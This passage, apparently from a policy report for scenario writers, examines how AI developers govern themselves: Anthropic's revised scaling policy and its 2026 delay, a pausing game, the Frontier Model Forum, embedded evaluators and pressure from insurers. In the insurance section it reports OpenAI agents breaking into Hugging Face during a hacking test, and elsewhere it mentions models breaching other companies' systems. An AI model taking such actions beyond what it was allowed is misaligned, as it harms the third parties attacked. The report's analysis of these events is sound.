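Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic gave three further reasons why the old policy no longer worked: ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others to act, politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. For the last reason, it cited a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

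The old pledge may also have discouraged Anthropic from honestly declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund list this among the justifications for the change.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The first is when Anthropic is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Neither promise would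 apply if a single careless competitor were close behind, although that is when Anthropic's argument about competition is strongest and when the public might most want somebody to stop.

One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any new reporting. The index shows similar retreats at three other companies, but not that they were copying Anthropic. Williams and Freund also argue that the pledge had made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to Anthropic, because breaking the pledge would have caused a scandal. A risk report in which the company admits to a high risk and then defends the release would probably attract less attention.

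They add that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. It could also have made more promises that do not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or Board approval before it releases models above a certain level of capability. These promises would be a relatively small burden, so it is harder to explain their absence by competition.

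Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the rewrite more favourably than they had at first. They had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The old policy also had an escape clause, broadened in its second version, that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protection. Similarly, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

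If they are right, a scorer who gave Anthropic full credit for its pause pledge in 2025 overestimated how far the policy bound the company. But the rewrite is also some evidence that the policy constrained Anthropic. The company changed the text publicly, with some damage to its reputation, before reaching the levels where the old requirements would have been hardest to meet. It would have had less reason to do so if it had felt free to ignore those requirements.

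### What the delays of 2026 cost

The clearest case of a policy making Anthropic do something expensive is the company's activation of its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, before the rewrite. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply with its own standard, and that it did so at reasonable cost. Outsiders can see that the safeguards exist, but they cannot easily tell what Anthropic gave up for them.

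Anthropic made a more visible sacrifice in late 2026. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, chief executive Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next frontier model. Pre-training, the first main stage of building it, would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they will hold back a model when something looks wrong.

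Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Mathur's account mentions only the training delay. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

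Anthropic's written policy does not seem to have required any of this. Amodei called the delay proactive and said that no safety incident had prompted it. He also said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which makes it unlikely that Anthropic was far enough ahead to trigger the first of its two promises to delay. The second promise applies only if every competitor has contained the risk, and he did not claim that. Since April the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause in other circumstances, and the November delay looks like a use of that freedom.

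Whether the delay hurt Anthropic is harder to settle. If its lead over its nearest competitor were three months, six weeks would be half of it, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Yet no financial loss is visible so far. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, and HuffPost Greece, citing the *Financial Times*, put the rise at 8 per cent. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks and had already fallen far from their first-day peak, so one day's movement is weak evidence. A company can also lose six weeks of sales while its share price rises for other reasons.

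Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this sets it back in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. A scorer needs to separate these cases, because a company that had no choice has not shown restraint.

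OpenAI also paused some training in 2026 and shelved the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions came in a year when AI models had breached other companies' systems during testing. They show that a developer can hold back valuable work, but they are evidence that its safety policy is binding only if the policy required them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisers, and that its policy lets the company adjust requirements in response to competitors. With that much discretion, executives could hold back a model that the policy allowed, or release one that their advisers wanted to stop.

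Anthropic promised less in February, and in November it did more than it had promised. A planner could draw opposite conclusions about private governance from these two events, but they are compatible if the planner scores promises and conduct separately. Anthropic's leaders were willing to slow down in November, but a different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from competitors, could decide otherwise without breaking the policy.

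### A scale from 0 to 4

Scenario writers need to reduce this evidence to a score that two people could agree on. The scale below measures how firmly a policy binds the company. To reach a level, a policy must also meet the requirements of every lower level.

| Score | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No policy | The company has published no document linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards |
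| 1 | Policy | The company has published one, but judges its own compliance |
| 2 | Checked by outsiders | An outside body with access to internal records reviews whether the company follows the policy |
| 3 | Kept at visible cost | The policy required a delay, a lost sale or a similar sacrifice that outsiders could see, and the company complied |
| 4 | Cannot be weakened by the company alone | A private body outside the company must agree before the company loosens the policy |

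Level 2 requires an outside check on whether the company followed its own procedure. Testing its models is not enough, because an outside laboratory might find that a model is dangerous without learning whether the company then followed that procedure. Level 3 counts a sacrifice only if the policy required it, since executives might have made the same decision without the policy. Level 4 requires a private body, perhaps an industry association, to prevent changes to the policy, because a law that did so would count on the state axis.

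Anthropic scores 2. It has a detailed policy and promises to commission an outside review of its compliance about once a year. By February 2026 it had also begun trial outside reviews of its risk reports. The 2 is weak because the annual review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were safe. A stricter scorer would want to read a completed review before going above 1. Anthropic does not reach 3 because its policy required the ASL-3 protections, whose cost was hard to see, but did not require the November delay, whose cost was easier to see. It cannot score 4 because the Board can rewrite the policy. Anthropic handles legal requirements such as those of SB 53 in separate documents, so scoring this policy on the private axis carries little risk of counting a law twice.

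xAI scores 1. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found some useful thresholds in its policy, but no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body. Nothing in the policy connects crossing a threshold to a decision about release, so in practice xAI is closer to 0 than its score suggests.

The scale doesn't measure how much a policy demands, so dropping the pause pledge would not by itself have changed Anthropic's score. A writer should therefore note beside each score whether the policy would ever oblige the company to stop, and under what conditions. As of July 2026, Anthropic's policy would do so only for highly capable models, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful too.

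To describe a whole industry, a writer also has to combine the scores of different companies. An average would hide the four developers that score 0 in the Institute's index. Anthropic argues that the least careful developers set the pace. If that is right, the lowest score among frontier companies matters at least as much as the average.

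## Measuring what developers can enforce on one another

A company that can rewrite its own policy might still keep its promises if other developers could penalize it for breaking them. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because developers had no such arrangement. A simple game-theory model shows why a developer is unlikely to pause alone and what an agreement between developers would need to contain.

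### A pausing game

Suppose two equally advanced developers, A and B, must each decide whether to pause work on their next model or race ahead. If both pause, they gain time to make their models safer, and each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, they take more risk for no lasting lead, and each gets 1. If only one pauses, it loses its customers and gets 0, while the other gets 4.

| | B pauses | B races |
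|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the leading developers. Promising to pause doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

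Now suppose an inspector can tell who is racing, and anyone caught loses 2. Racing against a developer that pauses now earns 2, while pausing earns 3. Racing against another racer earns −1, while pausing earns 0, so pausing is now the better choice in both cases. Without the penalty, racing gains a developer exactly 1 whatever the other does, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must be more than 1 to deter racing. If the inspector catches only 40 per cent of racers, a penalty of 2 becomes an average loss of 0.8, and racing is again the better choice.

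The agreement must also cover every significant competitor. If A signs and B doesn't, B races without penalty. A then gets 0 by pausing or −1 by racing, whereas it could have had 1 by not signing. A sensible company would therefore sign only if its competitors did too. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an offer of this kind from Anthropic, which says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

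The game may make pausing look harder to sustain than it is, because real developers face this choice repeatedly. If each would respond to a race by racing from then on, a developer that races first gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. It will keep pausing as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat works only if developers can see what the others are doing. It would also fail if one round of racing could win the whole contest, which is a real worry if AI starts building its own successors.

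Amodei disputes the payoffs. He argues that careful companies gain an advantage, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In the game, a reputation for care worth more than 1 would make pausing the best reply even without a penalty. His evidence is his own recruiting experience, and thezvi points out that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit. Even if Amodei is right, companies will copy a cheap practice more readily than one that loses them months of sales.

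### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main joint body, in July 2023, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta are also members, as Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, notes.

In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that the Forum worked out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, such as ways to get around a model's safeguards; threats, such as signs of who might be attacking; and "capabilities of concern", which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines as those with the potential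 to cause large-scale harm to society. For example, a member that finds a way to trick its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent could warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness.

The Frontier Model Forum also publishes issue briefs and technical reports. It has workstreams on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, on security, and on frontier safety policies. It gives research grants through its AI Safety Fund and announced a new group of recipients in December 2025.

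In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum mostly developed its information-sharing system. Its February *Progress Update* reports that the Forum spent the previous year designing the system and putting it into operation. In a May issue brief, the Forum distinguished voluntary sharing, which can be informal and depends on what both sides find useful, from incident reporting, which requires formal notification. These steps may help members respond to dangers faster, but they don't limit how fast anyone builds models.

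The Forum has little of what a pause would need in the game. It does not appear to have the power to inspect members' models, and there is no public sign that it has penalised or expelled a member. The six members that Just Security lists also include only three of the seven frontier developers that the Government Office for Science names: OpenAI, Google DeepMind (through Google) and Anthropic. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

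The Forum can still do useful work without these powers, because sharing a warning is a different problem from pausing. A company that tells others about a flaw loses little and can expect warnings in return. Sharing becomes harder when the information would help a competitor, as news of a surprising new capability might. For a scenario writer, the Forum is therefore evidence that developers cooperate when they have little to lose, but not much can be inferred from it about how they would act if cooperating seriously hurt their business.

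### The attempts to go further in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi strongly supports the letter and reads it as a request to prepare for later coordination.

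The letter is evidence that people inside the companies see their situation much as the game describes it. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no single company or country can slow things down alone. They also asked a government to help build the missing tools instead of asking their employers to build them jointly, which suggests they doubted the industry could do it without help.

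On 12 September, Amodei (2026) set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order.

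In terms of the game, the evaluators would provide verification, the agreement among developers would give them something to verify, and global coordination would bring in the outsiders. The penalty is the least developed part. Evaluators can embarrass a company by publishing what they find, but that may matter little to the company compared with the gains from racing. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. If Congress passed it, a public authority would presumably impose the penalty, and those rules would belong on the state axis.

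The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder's argument that, because laws take time, companies should work together voluntarily on standards while legislators deliberate.

### What happened to the evaluator pledges

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the September essay. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company would adopt the approach too.

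Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, had begun to receive this access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

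Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Before the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. There is much less public evidence that OpenAI has carried out its pledge, and no comparable account of a team working inside the company. By December, thezvi concluded that it was good that the labs were letting evaluators in, but that they were not providing the full employee-like access they had promised.

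A METR report from November shows how difficult verification could be. Anthropic had let METR interview its researchers and examine sensitive data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this project began well before the embedded-evaluator scheme and was separate from it. But the project measured the speed of AI development, which an agreement on pacing would have to limit.

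METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speedup could show other developers how to go faster.

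A company deciding whether to keep pausing would want proof that the others had paused, but that proof could help it race. This is a serious obstacle for any pact between competitors. An evaluator could get around it by seeing everything and publishing only a verdict, provided every competitor trusts the evaluator.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that nobody should trust METR to be one. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. He also considers its staff too small and stresses that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a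 regulator.

The point about revocation is the strongest of these, though it undermines punishment more than verification. If Anthropic suddenly expelled METR during an agreed pause, its competitors would have good reason to suspect that it had started racing, but nobody would yet have punished it.

### Whether developers may lawfully agree to slow down

Even if developers solved all these problems, their agreement might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a central US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", without considering the justification. An agreement to limit output is a standard example, and Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as one.

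He applies this to a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they have met set safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was of this kind.
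- If each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that can trigger pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work.
- If the companies formally agree to pause together, they risk being in breach per se.

Notification, verification and penalties for racing would make a pause work in the game, but they also create legal danger because they help to prove that an agreement exists.

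A safety defence might not succeed even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead accepts that a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the deal. Still, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by US state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

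Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. When the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice asked in February 2026 for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to create safe harbours, meaning categories of conduct they would treat as lawful, for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare in March suggested that Congress could copy an existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats. These proposals would clearly help with the Forum's kind of work, but an exemption for sharing information would not necessarily cover an agreement to stop training.

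The case against a special exemption is that existing law can already be used to distinguish good cooperation from bad. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that the form of a collaboration matters less than whether it is likely to harm consumers. This reasoning protects joint safety research well but gives little protection to a pause, which would restrict output, the first harm Mercatus lists. There is also good reason to keep any exemption narrow, since leading developers could use a "safety" pause to protect their position or keep prices high. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption.

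He thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop at set danger thresholds, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. But such a law would replace private governance with state governance. Even in a world with strong private governance and no state AI rules, the state would probably still have to permit developers to restrain one another, at least in the United States.

Antitrust law was not written for AI, but it may stop companies that sincerely want to restrain one another. Sceptics usually point instead to companies' fear of new laws. A state axis based only on AI rules would leave out antitrust law, so a writer who describes strong joint self-governance should say whether antitrust authorities allow it.

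### Signs of strength to look for

The game and the law together suggest what a writer should look for when scoring joint self-governance.

| Sign | What would count as strong | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | An evaluator that competitors trust reports whether each developer is keeping the agreement | METR works inside Anthropic, which can require redactions |
| Penalty | A developer that breaks the agreement loses money or something else it values | No known case |
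| Coverage | Every developer at or near the frontier has joined | The Forum lacks xAI and the leading Chinese developers |
| Staying power | A developer cannot leave or end inspections at will | Anthropic can end METR's access |
| Legal permission | Congress, the agencies or a court has made clear that the agreement is lawful | The agencies have asked for comments on guidance |

A joint statement or a meeting of chief executives should add little to the score, because neither changes the developers' payoffs. Penalties deserve the most weight, and a single case of developers penalizing a competitor for a breach would be better evidence than several new pledges. Coverage depends on whether the developers close to the lead take part. A small developer two months behind could undo the whole agreement by staying outside it, while one two years behind would not tempt anyone to race.

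## Measuring pressure from insurers and investors

There is no public case of one AI developer penalising another for breaking a safety promise. Insurers and investors may be better placed to penalise developers, because developers need their money. An insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to pay its claims, and an investor can vote against its directors or sell its shares. Before counting this as private governance, a writer has to check that the pressure exists and that it pushes towards safety.

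### How an insurer can change what a developer does

The most familiar way for insurers to influence developers is through the price of cover. Suppose a developer buys $50 million of cover, the most that Munich Re offers for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The insurer sees a 2 per cent chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so it expects to pay $1 million a year. It adds 25 per cent for costs and profit and charges $1.25 million. A monitoring system costing $400,000 a year would halve the chance of a claim. If the insurer then halves the premium, the developer saves $625,000 and comes out $225,000 ahead. If the insurer charges every company of that size the same, the developer saves nothing on its premium and may not buy the system.

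An insurer can also attach conditions to the cover, such as a test of every model before release. Conditions add a penalty to a private promise, which usually has none. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026), an interview with the insurance lawyer David Halbreich, the interviewer says that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, now ask AI companies for evaluation results. The interview also covers how the companies' answers can become warranties, which an insurer can use to deny a claim. A developer that told its insurer it tests every model, and then skipped a test, might lose its cover when it makes a claim.

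An exclusion removes a type of loss from an insurance policy, so the developer has to pay for that loss itself. This gives the developer more reason to be careful, but the insurer no longer has a financial interest in checking the developer's work for risks of that type of loss.

Finally, insurers can refuse to insure a company at all. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber insurance. A developer that was refused insurance could therefore lose sales long before anything went wrong.

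### Whether insurers really regulate

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. An insurer gains whenever a customer avoids an accident, and it sees claims from many customers. *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version from the Cato Institute, gives the example of Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. It deters thieves from stealing other people's cars too, so each owner gets only part of the benefit and too few buy one. Insurers cover many of those other cars, and they often gave a 20 per cent discount to owners who installed it.

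A developer pays the full cost of its AI safety research, but competitors can use much of what it learns. An insurer that covered several developers would pay fewer claims if the research prevented accidents at any of them, so it would have more reason to fund the research than a single developer would. Insurers have paid for crash tests and helped write fire codes. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2012) lists research and dealings with public regulators among seven ways that insurers regulate.

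The main objection is based on moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage. Much of what insurers do to make customers careful may only undo the carelessness that insurance encourages, so an insured developer should be compared with one that has no insurance, not with one whose insurer never checks on it. Trout accepts this standard but argues that insurance can still reduce harm overall if a company had too little reason to be careful in the first place. He thinks this is true of frontier developers because they are racing for market share.

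Cyber insurance is the closest test of pressure from insurers, and its record is poor. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how insurers sent out long questionnaires that missed important technical details. Because insurers couldn't measure a customer's security, they based premiums mostly on the customer's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. Brokers and customers resisted closer inspection. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. Some of the lawyers they supplied after an attack didn't want investigators to record which safeguards had been in place, because victims might use the record in court. Leaving out this information reduced the insurer's liability but made the next attack harder to prevent.

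Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously, and they agree on requiring some protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. He adds that even crude premiums make a company pay more as it does more risky business. Trout works for an AI insurer, though he completed the research before joining and the company did not fund it.

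Both sides agree that insurers need good information, which frontier AI makes easier to get in some ways and harder in others. There are so few developers that an insurer could afford to examine each one closely, and testing an AI model is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor. But having few customers also means having few claims to learn from, and the models change every few months. The insurer would also be reluctant to lose one of those customers by being strict.

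### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Most existing insurance policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. The insurance broker Aon estimates that such "silent" coverage accounts for more than 90 per cent of the AI risk that insurers cover. According to Trout, brokers generally expected these policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen up to 2025, such as those from false answers and copyright claims.

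Insurers have since prepared to withdraw some of this cover. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording for US insurers. It introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One form, *Exclusion* (2025), removes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from product liability cover. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* describes a broader form that also removes personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and can create text, images, audio, video or code.

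By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion, so the total does not show how many policies contain one. AIG, a large insurer, says it adopts the standard forms automatically.

These exclusions mostly concern businesses that use AI, but they could still affect developers. A bank whose insurer won't cover AI errors has more reason to ask the developer to pay for them. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that it had given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a limit. If such promises become common, developers will bear more of the cost of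 their models' mistakes, even if no insurer inspects them.

Specialist insurers such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI and Testudo sell AI-specific cover. They often base it on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an informal audit. Some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for a stated purpose. A developer with such a policy would have to go back to the insurer for each new model, giving the insurer regular chances to ask for changes. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. This could rule out most frontier models, since Anthropic concedes that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior".

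In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, a legal commentary on the incident, says that current insurance policies were not written for fully autonomous systems and suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each system. Verisk is now considering another optional exclusion, for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to use other insurers. Insurers have noticed the risk, but there is little public evidence that any has changed a frontier developer's terms because of its safety practices. Anthropic reported rising costs for the insurance that protects its directors and officers from personal liability, but companies generally pay more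 for this when they go public.

### Why catastrophes defeat the mechanism

The cover on offer is tiny beside the losses that worry AI safety researchers.

| Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Munich Re's limit for errors by AI models | Hindustan Times |
| About $10 billion | Worldwide cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack | Trout |
| About $20 billion | The most commercial cover any one company could probably buy | Trout |
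| Tens to hundreds of billions | Legal liabilities building up at the biggest AI companies, as specialist insurers see them | Hindustan Times |
| About $1.1 trillion | Capital behind all US property and casualty insurance | Trout |
| About $16 trillion | Cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States | Trout |

The chief executive of Testudo, a specialist insurer, says that the biggest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, and that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Specialist insurers have an interest in making the liabilities sound large, but Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. It had already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for. Standard policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure,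 so they would not cover some of the worst cases.

A shortage of cover also weakens the incentive to prevent a disaster. Suppose a developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt and has $20 billion of insurance. Its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but victims can collect at most $120 billion, so the developer and its insurer together expect to pay $120 million a year. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would spare the public $500 million of expected harm but save the developer and its insurer only $60 million, so neither has a financial reason to pay for it. If the possible harm doubled to $2 trillion, their expected bill would stay the same.

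Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed what the company and its insurer can pay, the company has no further financial reason to prevent even greater harm. The article proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a wrongdoer. A court could add them in a smaller case, where the company can still pay, to reflect the disaster its conduct might have caused. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends expanding punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

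Trout doubts that bankruptcy is the main problem. He found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion liability, although several AI start-ups probably could not. He also suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because competition and overconfidence influence them more. This is plausible, but he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the limit of commercial insurance. That amount is a poor guide to a trillion-dollar loss, which most of these companies could not pay.

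He proposes covering catastrophic risk through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Developers would insure one another, each paying according to its risk. His precedent is nuclear power, where early insurers had very little data but estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which was the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

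A mutual could inspect its members and charge careless ones more, which would give developers some of what a pact between them needs. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law, though not from the ban on boycotts. The exemption might not apply to a mutual that told its members to stop training models. Trout expects that governments may need to encourage a mutual or require developers to buy insurance, and legally required insurance would be a hybrid.

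Without such help, large developers will more likely insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already do this. A captive can set money aside for losses, but its parent controls it, so a writer should not count it as outside pressure.

### What shareholders and lenders can do

Shareholders can vote on proposals, such as one asking a company to report on the risks of its AI. In the United States these votes are usually advisory, so the board can ignore even a majority. Votes to elect directors matter more, but founders can control those too. At Meta and Alphabet, founders hold shares with ten votes each, while Amazon and Microsoft give every share one vote.

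Extra votes also make the published result hard to interpret. Suppose a founder owns 10 million shares with ten votes each and the public owns 90 million with one vote each. The founder has 10 per cent of the shares but 53 per cent of the votes. If 60 per cent of the public's votes favour a safety proposal and the founder opposes it, the company reports support of 28 per cent. A proposal with 28 per cent support at Microsoft would have the backing of far fewer outside shareholders. A fair comparison of AI votes at the four companies therefore excludes the founders' votes.

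A board seat gives an investor a say in hiring and dismissing the chief executive. That power is limited in AI because so much of a developer's value lies in its staff. When OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor in the company, and he soon returned. Trout notes that Californian law voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A director acting for an investor could face the same threat from employees.

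Lenders can write conditions into a loan and demand repayment if the borrower breaks them. They can also make an insurer's decision much more powerful by requiring borrowers to be insured. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped or limited terrorism cover. Banks often required that cover, so major construction projects stalled. An AI project could stall in the same way if its lender required liability insurance that the developer couldn't get. But the US government supported the terrorism insurance market, and some in the AI industry have already asked it to do the same for AI liability. If it agreed, developers would have less reason to fear losing their insurance.

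Investors can act on what companies disclose, but companies voluntarily disclose little about AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 AI risks. Of the top 100, 32 per cent acknowledged none. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. These figures measure only disclosure, since a company may manage a risk without mentioning it.

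Finally, investors can sell their shares, which can lower the share price and make it more expensive for the company to raise money and to pay staff in shares. This threat is weak when other buyers are waiting, as they were for Anthropic in 2026.

### Pressure for safety and pressure for speed

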